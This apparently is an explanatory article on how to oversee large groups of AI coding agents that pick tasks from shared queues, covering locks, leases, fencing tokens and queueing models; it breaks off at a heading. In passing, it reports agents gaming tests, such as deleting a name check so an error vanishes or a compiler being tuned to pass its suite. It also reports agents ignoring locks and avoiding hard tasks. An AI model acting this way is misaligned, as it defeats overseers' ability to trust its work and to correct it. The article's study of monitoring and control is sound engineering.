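# Overseeing large numbers of AI agents that pick their own tasks from shared queues

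## Push dispatch, shared queues and the meaning of oversight

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Developers now run groups of agents, from a handful to several hundred, on a single project, and need a way to decide which agent does each job. In some systems, a central component assigns every job. In others, the agents choose jobs from a shared queue, a list that they can all read, and each returns for another job when it finishes. The queue may be a text file, a message queue or the issue tracker where a software team keeps its bugs and plans.

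The choice between these designs affects oversight as well as speed. With a central dispatcher, a person can find out before a task starts which agent will do it, and can watch, restrict or halt that agent. With a shared queue, nobody knows which agent will do a task until one claims it, which means recording that the task is reserved so that other agents leave it alone.

### Agents and the software around them

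Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from workflows in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step based on its interpretation of the last result. A coding agent might read an error message, open the file it points to, change a line, run the tests, and change the line again if a test fails.

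The harness is the ordinary software around the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. In practice, it usually records the output too. Some writers use "scaffold" to mean much the same thing.

A harness can be very small. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The core of the harness was a few lines of script that ran in an endless loop. The script started a session of Anthropic's model Claude with a fixed set of written instructions, saved the output to a log file, and started a new session when the old one ended. The loop contained nothing about compilers, and the model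 worked out what to do next from the instructions and the state of the project. A programmer can tell from the script exactly what the harness will do, but has no comparable way to tell what the model will choose.

### One task by two routes

Suppose an online shop's checkout form rejects surnames with an apostrophe, so a customer called O'Brien cannot pay. An employee writes a ticket asking for a repair. The shop has twenty coding agents.

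Under push dispatch, a central dispatcher decides which worker gets which task, and when. The dispatcher may be a conventional program or another agent. It reads the O'Brien ticket, determines that the work can start, and sends the ticket to agent 7. Agent 7 decides which files to open, what to change and which tests to run to repair the form, but not whether to take the job. When it reports a repair, the dispatcher closes the ticket or passes the work to a reviewer.

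Such dispatchers differ in how much they do. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) describes a routing pattern, in which a central agent forwards each request to the right specialist, and a managerial pattern, in which a master agent also breaks a large job into parts and keeps the parts in order. The rule for picking a worker can be much simpler than either, such as strict rotation or choosing the worker with the fewest jobs waiting.

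Under pull allocation, a worker asks for or takes a task when it is ready for one. The employee puts the same O'Brien ticket on the shared queue without naming a worker. Agent 12 finishes its current task, looks at the queue, claims the ticket and begins. The employee decided that the job should exist, and the queue's rules made it open to claims. Agent 12 got the job because it came to the queue when it did. It then has the same freedom in how it does the repair that agent 7 would have had.

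This vocabulary is older than language models. *Workflow Resource Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2005) studied office software that routes work such as travel approvals to staff. It traced a piece of work from its creation, through an offer to one or more workers or an allocation to one of them, to its start and its completion or failure, and marked whether the system or the worker triggers each step. Unlike an offer, an allocation commits the worker to doing the work. A system can therefore offer a ticket to five people and one of them can then accept it, in which case the system triggers the first step and a worker triggers the second. Push and pull describe single steps better than whole systems, so asking who triggers a given step is usually more informative than asking which label a product carries.

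### What the worker gets to decide

Pull allocation covers several arrangements that give the worker quite different amounts of discretion, and discussions of "self-assigning" agents often run them together.

In the narrowest form of task picking, an agent asks for work and receives the next task in order. Agent 12 gets the O'Brien ticket because that ticket was first in the queue. The agent decides only when it starts. Message-queue software has let ordinary programs work this way for years.

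Free choice is pull allocation in which the worker also chooses which open task to take. Under free choice, Agent 12 could skip the O'Brien ticket and correct a spelling mistake on the help page instead. Part of the compiler project worked this way. The project had no orchestrating agent to assign tasks. While the compiler was failing many separate tests, each agent picked a different failing test to work on. Carlini reports that in most cases an agent took up the "next most obvious" problem.

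A worker may also create tasks. While repairing the checkout form, agent 12 finds the same faulty name check in the newsletter sign-up and adds a ticket for it. Another agent can claim and finish that ticket before any person has read it. The compiler agents could also create tasks, since their instructions were to break the problem into small pieces and work out what to do next.

| Arrangement | Who writes the tasks | Who selects a worker's task | Who sets the moment |
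|---|---|---|---|
| Push dispatch | People or a central component | The dispatcher | The dispatcher |
| Next task in order | People or a central component | The ordering rule of the queue | The worker, by asking |
| Free choice | People or a central component | The worker | The worker |
| Free choice with task creation | The workers too | The worker | The worker |

Creating tasks and choosing among them are separate powers, and an agent can hold one without the other, so the table's rows do not form a single scale. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design at the code-editor company Cursor, in which planner agents write tasks without knowing which agent, if any, has picked them up. Worker agents take those tasks and complete them without seeing the larger project.

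Real systems mix these arrangements, sometimes within one session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of its coding tool in which one session leads and others work as teammates. The lead creates tasks on a shared list and can assign them by name. A teammate that finishes its work can also pick up the next task that has no owner and no unfinished prerequisite. A teammate might be assigned the O'Brien ticket, then claim its next ticket itself. In many configurations teammates can create tasks too, and the user can install a script that blocks a new task as it is being created. Product descriptions do not always make clear who chooses the tasks. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes agents that pull work from a tracker, although in the system it covers, OpenAI's Symphony, a central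 program decides which tickets to dispatch.

### Why developers adopted pull allocation

The oldest reason is that tasks differ in length. RabbitMQ's *Work Queues*, a tutorial for a widely used message queue, describes two workers that receive tasks in strict rotation. If every odd-numbered task is heavy and every even-numbered one is light, one worker is constantly busy and the other does hardly anything. The remedy is to deliver a new task to a worker only after it has finished its current task.

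In an invented example, two workers share ten tasks that alternate between ten minutes and one minute. Under strict rotation, one worker gets all five long tasks and finishes after 50 minutes, while the other is idle after 5. If each worker instead takes the next task in order whenever it becomes free, the batch is done after 32 minutes. A dispatcher that knew the lengths in advance could do as well, but the length of an agent's task is hard to know before the agent has tried it.

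Waiting causes a related loss. In an earlier design at Cursor, a lead agent assigned tasks to workers under a plan fixed at the start. Lin found this design "bottlenecked by the slowest worker", and the next version no longer had to wait for all the workers.

Limited human attention was another reason to use shared queues. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI who gave agents their tasks by hand could comfortably manage three to five sessions at once. With a queue, engineers don't have to hand out the tasks themselves.

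Agents do not need to choose their own tasks to avoid idleness. A queue can give out tasks in order, and a program can do this instead of an overstretched person. The case for letting agents choose is that nobody may know at the start how best to divide a large project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gives this as the reason for Cursor's first attempt with many agents. Planning ahead seemed too rigid, so agents of equal status checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and claimed their own tasks. The attempt failed, and the team switched to planners and workers. Carlini's agents, however, chose their own tasks throughout and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. These are engineering accounts of projects with different models, tests and instructions, so they cannot settle how much free choice helped or hurt. The case for taking the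 next task in order is firmer, because it follows from the arithmetic of waiting times.

### Control and oversight

Overseeing a group of agents can mean reading their logs afterwards or being able to stop them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that laws and standards for AI blur these meanings, and they distinguish control from oversight. They start from Cullen and Brennan's research on company boards, which defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as observing what others do, with or without intervening afterwards.

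For AI systems, Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. Control uses technical or operational measures before or during an operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them and give people a reason to prevent future ones. They call the two together supervision.

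In the shop, an automatic test that rejects any repair that breaks payment is a control. An engineer exercises oversight when she reads through last week's repairs and finds that agent 12 made the O'Brien error disappear by deleting the name check. Her discovery protects future customers only if she can reverse the change or tighten the tests. Manheim and Homewood point out that oversight meant to prevent harm always depends on some control. But control needs either limits that someone has defined beforehand or a person who judges in real time, and in this example nobody had written a test for a missing name check.

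Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends partly on what one includes in the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a quality inspector at the end of a factory line. Her inspection is oversight if she is considered outside the system, but a control if she is considered part of it. A reviewer placed between agent 12 and the live shop can be described either way. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided that the people in charge state what the supervision is for and how it achieves that.

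They are less tolerant of approval steps in which nobody exercises judgement, and agent software contains such steps. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate can begin in a read-only mode, draw up a plan and ask the lead to approve it. The software approves the request as soon as it arrives, without any review by the lead. The teammate's later edits and commands remain subject to the usual permission prompts, so a person may still decide whether to allow them.

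The practical methods fall under monitoring, authorisation and intervention. Monitoring means observing what agents do, live or from records. Authorisation means deciding what an agent may do, in advance or when it asks. Intervention means changing work already under way by stopping an agent, redirecting it or taking back its task. Anthropic's agent teams offer a simple form of each. The user can open a teammate's transcript, receive teammates' permission prompts in the lead session, and stop a selected teammate with one key.

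Authorisation is a form of control because it happens before the agent acts. Monitoring can serve either control or oversight. It serves control when someone learns from it in time that an agent needs stopping, and oversight when someone reviews the record afterwards. The engineer exercises control if she halts agent 12 while it is deleting the name check, but if she restores the check the following week, Manheim and Homewood would class her correction as remedial oversight.

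## How agents claim tasks, and how claims fail

The engineer can halt agent 12 while it is deleting the name check only if she knows agent 12 has the O'Brien ticket. Her evidence is the claim, which agent 12 itself has to make and which can be missing or out of date.

The basic difficulty is a race between agents to claim the same task. Suppose agents 12 and 15 read the queue within the same second. Both find the O'Brien ticket open, write their names beside it, and start work. The later entry replaces the earlier one, so the queue lists only one of the two agents working on the ticket. To prevent this, checking that a task is open and entering a name must be a single step that no other agent can interrupt, which programmers call an atomic step.

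Agents can claim tasks using an ordinary file system. In an example from *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, each agent tries to create a folder named after the task it wants. If two agents want the same task, the operating system creates the folder for the one that asks first and returns an error to the other, which then picks a different task.

### Locks on tasks and locks on lists

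An exclusive lock is a marker that only one agent can hold at a time. An agent requests the lock, does the work it covers, and releases it. A lock on a single task is itself the claim, so the agent keeps it until the task ends and blocks only agents that want the same task. If the lock covers the whole list, every other agent must wait to edit the list, so an agent should hold it only long enough to enter its name.

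Most such locks are advisory, meaning that a lock conflicts only with other attempts to take the same lock and does not stop a program from changing the file without it. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, describes a system of this kind used at Google. Google's engineers rejected mandatory locks, partly because their programmers already wrote code to check that the right lock was in place. A conventional program runs such a check every time, but a language model with a written instruction to take the lock first may follow it one time and skip it the next.

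### The compiler project's lock files

Carlini's compiler experiment, published in February 2026, used one lock per task. Its 16 agents ran the model Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. They shared code through git, which records versions of a project and merges changes from several authors. Each agent edited a private copy and sent, or "pushed", its changes to a common one.

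To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file that served as a lock into a folder called current_tasks. One agent might create parse_if_statement.txt while another created codegen_function_definition.txt. Git rejects a push from a copy that lacks the latest changes. When two agents tried to claim the same task, the second therefore had to fetch the shared copy, found the first agent's file there, and chose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, pushed the result and deleted its lock file. Each new session began in a fresh container. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent and that the agents were able to resolve them.

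The project had no orchestrating agent and no process for managing its larger goals. Over two weeks it used nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and wrote 140 million. The resulting compiler, 100,000 lines of Rust code, could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. However, its output ran less efficiently than that of GCC, the long-established free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also used GCC to produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

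The lock files worked while there were many separate failing tests to lock. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different open-source program to compile, such as the database SQLite. The agents then got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents did not help. A lock on "compile the kernel" would have shut out 15 of them, and narrower locks were no use until somebody had identified the smaller problems to lock.

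Carlini split the problem by using GCC as a trusted reference. A new test harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then worked, the problem was not in the files that the agents' compiler had built. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow the search. Different agents then found different bugs in different files. The method still missed some faults because two files could each work alone but fail together, and finding those pairs took another round of testing.

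Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and feedback, and concluded that the tests must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". With no dispatcher or human reviewer, the agents rely on test results both to find unclaimed work and to decide when to delete a lock file and move on. A faulty test therefore makes the record of finished work wrong. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check with stricter enforcement to prevent this.

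An outside review of the code supports his worry. Lattner (2026), who has had a long career in compilers, judged the project in *The Claude C Compiler* to be real progress, comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices suggested to him that the compiler had been optimised to pass tests, and he expected it to generalise poorly beyond its test suite. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the description published with the code, contains one paragraph by a human, who advises against using the compiler because nobody has validated its correctness.

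### One lock for twenty agents

In Cursor's first design, also from 2026, agents of equal status claimed their tasks in a shared coordination file, and an agent had to hold the file's lock while editing it.

The agents handled the lock badly. Lin reports that they held it too long or forgot to release it, and that some failed while holding it or tried to take a lock they already had. Others updated the file without taking the lock. More detailed prompting did not help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting explicitly on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

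Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, according to one of Lin's accounts, or of one to three, according to the other. They spent most of their time waiting. A lock can cause this kind of slowdown. If an agent spends ten minutes on each task and holds the lock for five of them, it finishes six tasks an hour working alone. Because only one agent can hold the lock at a time, a group of any size can finish at most twelve tasks an hour, which is the output of two agents. If each agent held the lock for one second per task, the limit would be the output of 600 agents.

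Carlini's agents also took and released their own locks, so who managed the locks does not explain the contrast between the two projects. The scope of the lock is a likelier explanation, though the projects differed in other ways too. In the compiler project, an agent that forgot to delete a lock file blocked one task, whereas an agent that forgot to release Cursor's lock blocked every other agent. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend having the system manage locks where possible, arguing that agents need far more sophistication to manage locks themselves than to work in a system that enforces the rules for them.

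### Optimistic concurrency

Cursor next tried optimistic concurrency, which does without a lock. The agents could read the shared state freely, and a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. One way to build this is to give each ticket a version number that rises with every change. A claim then goes as follows:

1. Agent 12 reads the O'Brien ticket, which is open and at version 7.
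2. It asks the queue to enter its name, on condition that the ticket is still at version 7.
3. The queue compares the versions and enters the name in one atomic step. The ticket moves to version 8.
4. Agent 15, which also read version 7, sends the same request. The queue refuses it. Agent 15 reads the ticket again, finds it taken and looks for another.

Git's refusal of an out-of-date push works on the same principle, so Carlini's agents were in effect acquiring their locks optimistically.

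Lin found this approach simpler and more robust than locking. It reduced the overhead but left the agents confused about their shared work, and they still avoided hard tasks.

An agent that loses a race for a claim wastes only one reading of a ticket, but losing a race over finished work wastes much more. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by applying two classical database methods to everything agents read and wrote during their tasks. Under two-phase locking, an agent locks each item before reading or writing it and keeps all its locks until it finishes. Under the optimistic method, an agent works without locks, and if anything it read has changed by the end, it discards its work and starts again.

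The researchers deliberately chose ten workloads in which the agents' work overlapped. Two-phase locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents waited for each other's locks, and ran only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. The optimistic method caused 0.95 restarts per trial, ran slightly slower than one agent at a time, and used 1.83 times the tokens. With no coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials passed. Because the workloads were chosen for overlap, that pass rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary tasks conflict.

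Lyu and colleagues' own method notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read. The notified agent then decides whether its plan still holds and repairs any affected steps. This method came within 5% of the correctness of having agents work one at a time, and was 1.4 times as fast. But it depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials with an inexpensive model, the notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered.

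### Leases

A lock file or a name on a ticket lasts until somebody removes it. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ran a command that killed its own loop. If it held a lock file at that moment, the file would have stayed in the folder, and the task would have looked to the other agents as if it were still in progress.

A lease is a claim that lapses after a set time unless the agent renews it. Amazon's message queue, SQS, calls its version a visibility timeout. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, the queue hides a message from other workers for a fixed period after one worker takes it. The worker deletes the message when it has finished. If the worker crashes or runs over time, the message becomes visible again and another worker can take it.

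If the lease is too long, a dead agent's task sits idle, and if it is too short, a second agent starts the task while the first is still working on it. The SQS default of 30 seconds would be too short for most coding agents, since a model may spend minutes reasoning between two actions. For work of uncertain length, AWS advises starting with a short period, such as two minutes, and extending it with a regular signal known as a heartbeat. Even with extensions, a message reappears in the queue no later than 12 hours after the worker first received it. An operator can also set the queue to move a message that has failed several times to a separate "dead-letter" queue for someone to examine.

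A language model is a poor choice for sending the heartbeat. Carlini found that Claude could not tell the time and, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. The harness can send the heartbeat reliably, but the signal then shows only that the harness is running, so an agent making no progress would keep its lease. Leases therefore detect crashes much better than wasted effort. A hard limit like the one in SQS gives some protection against wasted effort.

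Even a working lease does not guarantee that only one agent works on a task. AWS warns that SQS may occasionally deliver a message twice during the period when it should be hidden. A more general cause of duplicate work is an agent that stalls and then recovers.

### An agent that wakes up late

Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes how a program can pause for longer than its lease on a lock lasts, then resume as though it still held the lock. His remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a program acquires the lock. The program includes its number with every write, and the storage service rejects any write whose number is lower than one it has already processed.

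Suppose a lease on the O'Brien ticket lasts 10 minutes and a harness renews it every 2 minutes. Each renewal resets the remaining time to 10 minutes and leaves the token unchanged.

| Minute | What happens | Holder shown in the queue | Highest token the code store has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent A claims the ticket with token 34 and reads the checkout code | A | None yet |
| 2 | A's harness renews the lease, which now runs to minute 12 | A | None yet |
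| 3 | A's machine freezes, harness included | A | None yet |
| 12 | The lease lapses, and agent B claims the ticket with token 35 | B | None yet |
| 13 | B saves a repair | B | 35 |
| 15 | A wakes and tries to save its own repair with token 34, and the store refuses | B | 35 |

Without the token, everything is the same until minute 15. A then resumes with the code it read before the freeze, completes its repair and writes the whole file back. The store cannot distinguish this write from a legitimate one, so it overwrites B's repair. Database engineers call this a lost update. The queue still lists B as the holder, so when B closes the ticket, the shop is running A's code but the queue attributes it to B. An engineer who later investigates why the repair behaves oddly will open B's log instead of A's.

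A cannot protect itself by checking the clock before it writes, because the freeze may fall between the check and the write. A slow network can have the same effect by delivering a request after its lease has expired. Kleppmann's post criticized one locking algorithm, Redlock, whose author published a rebuttal, but the pause problem exists whoever is right about Redlock. The documentation of etcd, a data store that offers leases, describes the same false expiry and recommends the same numbered tokens. Burrows had described an equivalent check at Google ten years before Kleppmann.

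The store's check can fail if it compares a token only with those it has already received. If B had still been reading the code at minute 15, the store would have had no record of token 35 and would have accepted A's write. Burrows describes a stricter check, in which the receiving server can check the token against its own up-to-date copy of the lock service's records.

Tokens also protect only the services that check them. If the ticket told the agent to email the customer, an ordinary mail server would send both A's message and B's. Ending an agent's access when its lease ends would prevent some of these failures.

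A queue needs more of this machinery when a double claim would do more harm. Kleppmann distinguishes locks for efficiency, whose failure means paying for the same work twice, from locks for correctness, whose failure corrupts data. Two agents summarising the same document waste a little money, but two agents changing a shop's checkout form can stop it from taking payments.

### Claiming in Claude Code agent teams

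Anthropic's agent teams combine several of these methods. Each task on the shared list is pending, in progress or completed. In a walkthrough on alexop.dev, a teammate claims a task with a tool call that sets the task's status to "in progress" and enters the teammate's name as owner. The software locks the file during the claim so that two teammates cannot claim the same task at once.

The software also relies on these statuses to ensure that a teammate can claim only tasks without unfinished prerequisites. Suppose one ticket repairs the shop's shared name check and a second updates the newsletter form to use the repaired check. When a teammate marks the first ticket as completed, the software automatically opens the second for claiming.

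This makes the accuracy of the list more important. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The newsletter ticket would stay blocked after the repair was finished, because the list would still show the repair as in progress. Anthropic advises checking whether the work is done, then correcting the status by hand or having the lead prompt the teammate. A user can also install a script that runs when a teammate marks a task complete and rejects the change if, for example, the tests fail. The script guards against tasks being marked complete too early, but it doesn't help when a teammate doesn't mark its finished task complete, because then it never runs.

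The task list does not always match the work under way. When a user resumes an old session, the software restores the list but not teammates that ran inside the main terminal, so a task may appear in progress under the name of an agent that no longer exists. Agents without the task tools coordinate by message instead, and their work never appears on the list.

### Conflicts between agents with valid claims

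A claim stops two agents from doing the same task at the same time, but it does not stop an agent from repeating a task that another has finished. Sarkar (2026) examined this in *Before the Pull Request* with 32 simulated agents, simple programs that drew tasks from a common pool. With no coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated finished work. Leases alone reduced this share only to 64%. When the agents also consulted a shared record of finished tasks, the share fell to zero, and the number of distinct tasks completed per round rose from 2.33 to 8.

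The zero follows almost directly from the set-up, since these agents always checked and obeyed the record, which language models may not do. The result for leases is more informative, because it shows that a claim does little once its holder has released it. Repeated work can also be harder to spot in real projects than in Sarkar's pool of labelled tasks. Carlini noticed that models often re-implement functions that a project already has, and gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

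Agents working on separate tasks can also interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may reason for minutes while a tool acts in milliseconds, so other agents have time to change what the model has just read. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live group of servers. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some software wherever it was running, while another was preparing a trial copy of one of the affected services. The first agent listed the services to repair before the trial copy existed, and the second then made its copy from the faulty version before the repair. Both reported success. The trial copy stayed faulty and raised no alarm, because it would serve no customers until the next release. The agents had different tasks and changed different objects, so neither a claim on each task nor a rule against editing the same files would have helped.

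The same thing happens in code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests pairs of changes that each work alone and that git can merge without reporting a conflict. In tasks built around 12 functions of the web framework Django, 97% of pairs interfered. Telling an agent about the other's completed change fixed 82% of the failures. The researchers designed the tasks to interfere, and changes that survive review in real projects rarely contain such conflicts, so the study shows how this interference can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in practice.

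### The claim record as evidence

The shop's engineer relies mainly on the claim record to tell who is changing the checkout form. Suppose she decides at minute 14 to stop all work on the O'Brien ticket. The queue lists agent B, so she halts B. At minute 15 agent A resumes work on the ticket, because the lapse of its lease changed the queue's entry but didn't stop A.

Between minutes 3 and 12, the queue listed A as the holder although A was doing nothing. A lease limits how long this error can last. With a 10-minute lease, the queue can list a crashed agent as the holder for at most 10 minutes after its last renewal, whereas a forgotten lock file or an uncorrected task status can show the wrong holder indefinitely. But no lease, however short, limits how long a stalled agent may wait before acting again.

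A manager would learn more from the history of claims than from the current entry. In the compiler project, git kept that history, so anyone can see the agents taking out locks. Sarkar's system goes further and logs each renewal, release, expiry and refused claim. He notes that a refused claim never becomes a code change, so a manager who looks only at submitted changes cannot see agents competing for the same work. However, his leases are advisory, so an agent can ignore them and work without making a claim that the system could log. Similarly, some of Cursor's agents edited the coordination file without holding its lock.

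To find such agents, the engineer needs a second record that does not depend on their cooperation. If the code store logs the token and sender of every attempted write, she can compare that log with the queue. A write with an old token, or with none, reveals an agent working on a task that the queue does not show it holding.

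## Which decisions the centre loses when agents choose their work

Even with an accurate claim record, the shop's engineer can see who has the O'Brien ticket only after an agent has taken it. Choosing who does a task is only one of the decisions in allocating work, and a system that gives up one of these decisions may keep the others. In the table, "the centre" means the people in charge and the software that applies their rules, whether that is a dispatcher or the queue's code.

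| Decision | Push dispatch | Next task in order | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks exist | The centre | The centre | The centre |
| The order in which tasks start | The centre | The centre, through the queue's ordering rule | The agents |
| Who does each task | The centre | Nobody; the task goes to whichever agent asks next | The agent that claims it |
| When a task starts | The centre | The agent, by asking | The agent, by claiming |
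| How many tasks run at once | The centre | The centre, through the number of agents and any limit on claims | The centre, by the same means |
| Whether to accept the result | The centre | The centre | The centre |

Under all three arrangements, the centre can still decide which tasks exist, how many run at once and which results to accept. It can also give these decisions away by letting agents add tickets or close their own without a check, but agents can choose their tasks without this.

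Under next-in-order pull, no agent can skip a ticket, so the centre gives up fewer decisions than it does under free choice. When agents choose freely, they also decide the order of the work and whether a ticket gets done at all. If every agent keeps skipping a ticket, they have in effect cancelled it, although the queue still shows it as open.

The centre also loses some control over which tasks are done together. It can limit the shop to five tickets at a time, but the agents choose which five. A dispatcher could hold back a change to the newsletter form while another agent rewrites the name check that the form uses. With a shared queue, somebody has to foresee the conflict and make one ticket a prerequisite for the other, or two agents may work on them at once.

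### Matching tasks to agents

When agents choose their own work, the main thing the centre loses is the chance to judge a match between agent and task before it is made. A dispatcher can send a checkout repair to the agent that has the payment tests, or hold the ticket until that agent is free. It can also refuse to start the work, for instance because the shop is in the middle of a sale. When agents choose, the centre learns of the match only when an agent claims the ticket. If the agent starts work immediately, a person can refuse only after the work has begun.

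Losing the choice of which agent takes which task matters more when the agents run different models, have different tools or access, or have already read different parts of the project in their current session. Carlini's 16 compiler agents all ran the same model in identical containers, so it can hardly have mattered which of them took a given failing test.

A shared queue can still test each claim before recording it. The atomic step that compares version numbers can also compare the ticket's requirements with the agent's tools, and refuse the claim if they don't match. OpenAI's Symphony has rules of this kind in its scheduler. Microsoft's Apollo, which assigns jobs to machines in data centres, is an older example. CamSaS, a systems research project at the University of Cambridge, describes it in a 2016 survey of job schedulers. Several schedulers in Apollo choose placements independently,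 and each machine then checks the placements sent to it for conflicts and accepts or rejects them.

A check of this kind evaluates one pairing of agent and task at a time, so it is weaker than a good dispatcher. Suppose agent 7 succeeds on 90% of payment tickets and 95% of help-page tickets, while agent 12 succeeds on 50% and 90%. One ticket of each kind is open. A dispatcher would give agent 7 the payment ticket and agent 12 the help page, for an expected 1.8 successes out of two. If agent 7 comes to the queue first and picks the help page, where it is most likely to succeed, agent 12 gets the payment ticket and the expected number falls to 1.45. A rule that refuses any agent with a success rate below 60% would stop agent 12, but the payment ticket would then wait for agent 7 to return. The rule would still allow agent 7's claim on the help page, which caused the problem, because agent 7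 succeeds on 95% of those tickets.

Agents can recover some of the matching without a central dispatcher if a fixed formula makes the choice. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, give each agent its own queues and a small routing program that decides whether to keep a task or forward it to a neighbouring agent. The program computes a score for each neighbour:

score = (own backlog − neighbour's backlog) + V × (neighbour's success rate − own success rate)

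Backlogs and success rates are both specific to the type of task, and V sets the weight of skill relative to congestion. With V at 10, an agent that has six maths tasks and a 50% success rate would score a neighbour with four tasks and a 90% success rate at 2 + 4 = 6. If the neighbour had ten tasks, the score would be −4 + 4 = 0. The program forwards the task when the best score exceeds a set margin.

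Huang and colleagues found in tests that routing tasks by success rate as well as backlog gave more accurate answers than routing by backlog alone. The full system completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks in a given time as the comparison methods, partly because it ran many tasks at once. The success rates came from a warm-up period on tasks whose answers software could check. A shop would find it harder to build such a record for repairs whose faults may surface weeks later.

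A second reply is that workers who pull their own tasks are not overloaded, whereas a dispatcher has to find out who is busy and may get it wrong.

Some dispatchers assign every task without considering the task or the worker. In RabbitMQ's example of strict rotation, this gives one worker all the heavy tasks. The engineer can still look up an assignment and cancel it before the agent starts, which she can't do with a queue that has no checks. A queue that tests claims against sensible rules probably gives her more useful control than strict rotation, but less than a dispatcher that has good information about its agents.

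### The queueing comparison of push and pull

Queueing theory allows a more exact comparison of speed. In *A Fair Comparison of Pull and Push Strategies in Large Distributed Networks*, Minnebo and Van Houdt model a large network of identical computers, or nodes, each of which processes its own queue of jobs in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at each node at random, at an average rate λ (lambda), and take one unit of time to process on average, so λ is also the load, the share of time a node is busy.

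The nodes even out their queues by sending probes, short messages to another node picked at random. Under pull, an idle node sends the probes and takes a job if the node it reaches has one waiting. Under push, a node with jobs waiting sends the probes and hands over a job if the node it reaches is idle. The model assumes probes and transfers take no time.

Earlier comparisons had often let one strategy send more probes than the other. Minnebo and Van Houdt hold the overall probe rate R equal, where R is the average number of probes per node per unit of time. They then derive the mean response time D, from a job's arrival to its completion, for an infinitely large network:

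- Pull: D = (1 + R) / (1 − λ + R)
- Push: D = λ / ((1 − λ)(λ + R)) when R is below λ² / (1 − λ), and D = 1 otherwise

Both formulas come from D = 1 + λ / ((1 − λ)(1 + r)), where r is the rate at which a node sends probes while looking for a partner. At the same r, push and pull produce exactly the same queues, because an idle node and an overloaded one are equally likely to meet whichever one is searching. The strategies differ in how many probes a given r requires. Under pull, the idle nodes search, and they make up a share 1 − λ of the network, so R = (1 − λ)r. Substituting r = R / (1 − λ) gives the pull formula. Under push, only nodes with waiting jobs search, and these are rare at low load and common at high load.

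With one probe per node per unit of time (R = 1), the formulas give these response times, in multiples of the average job length:

| Load λ | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.82 | 4.74 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 9.74 |

If jobs take ten minutes on average and the system is at 90% load, a job spends about 18 minutes in the system under pull and 47 under push. At 50% load, push is faster, with a job spending 10 minutes in the system compared with a little over 13 under pull.

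Push has the lower response time whenever the load λ and probe rate R satisfy λ² / (1 − λ) < 1 + R. Push is therefore faster at any probe rate when the load is below about 0.618, and at R = 1 it is faster up to a load of about 0.73. When the load is low, overloaded nodes using push soon find idle ones, while idle nodes using pull waste most of their probes on nodes with no work to pass on. At high load, push wastes more probes because few nodes are idle. As the load approaches 1, the response time approaches 1 + 1/R under pull but grows without limit under push. A mixture of the two strategies never beats the better one at the same total probe rate.

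Simulations of finite networks agree with the formulas, though less closely for pull. With 100 nodes and R = 1, the push formula was off by about 1% and the pull formula by as much as 9% at high load. The load at which the better strategy changes was almost the same in the simulations as in the formulas.

A developer cannot use these thresholds to decide when to replace a dispatcher with a shared queue, because neither strategy in the model has a central dispatcher, and agents that can all read one list do not need to probe at random for work. The general lesson carries over better than the thresholds do. When workers are nearly always busy, it is efficient to let the few free ones look for work.

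The model also measures speed but not control. It treats all jobs as identical and all nodes as identical, so no job can go to the wrong node. Nodes can't refuse jobs or choose easy ones over hard ones. A shop could therefore have an excellent D even if its agents were quickly repairing the wrong things.

### What agents choose

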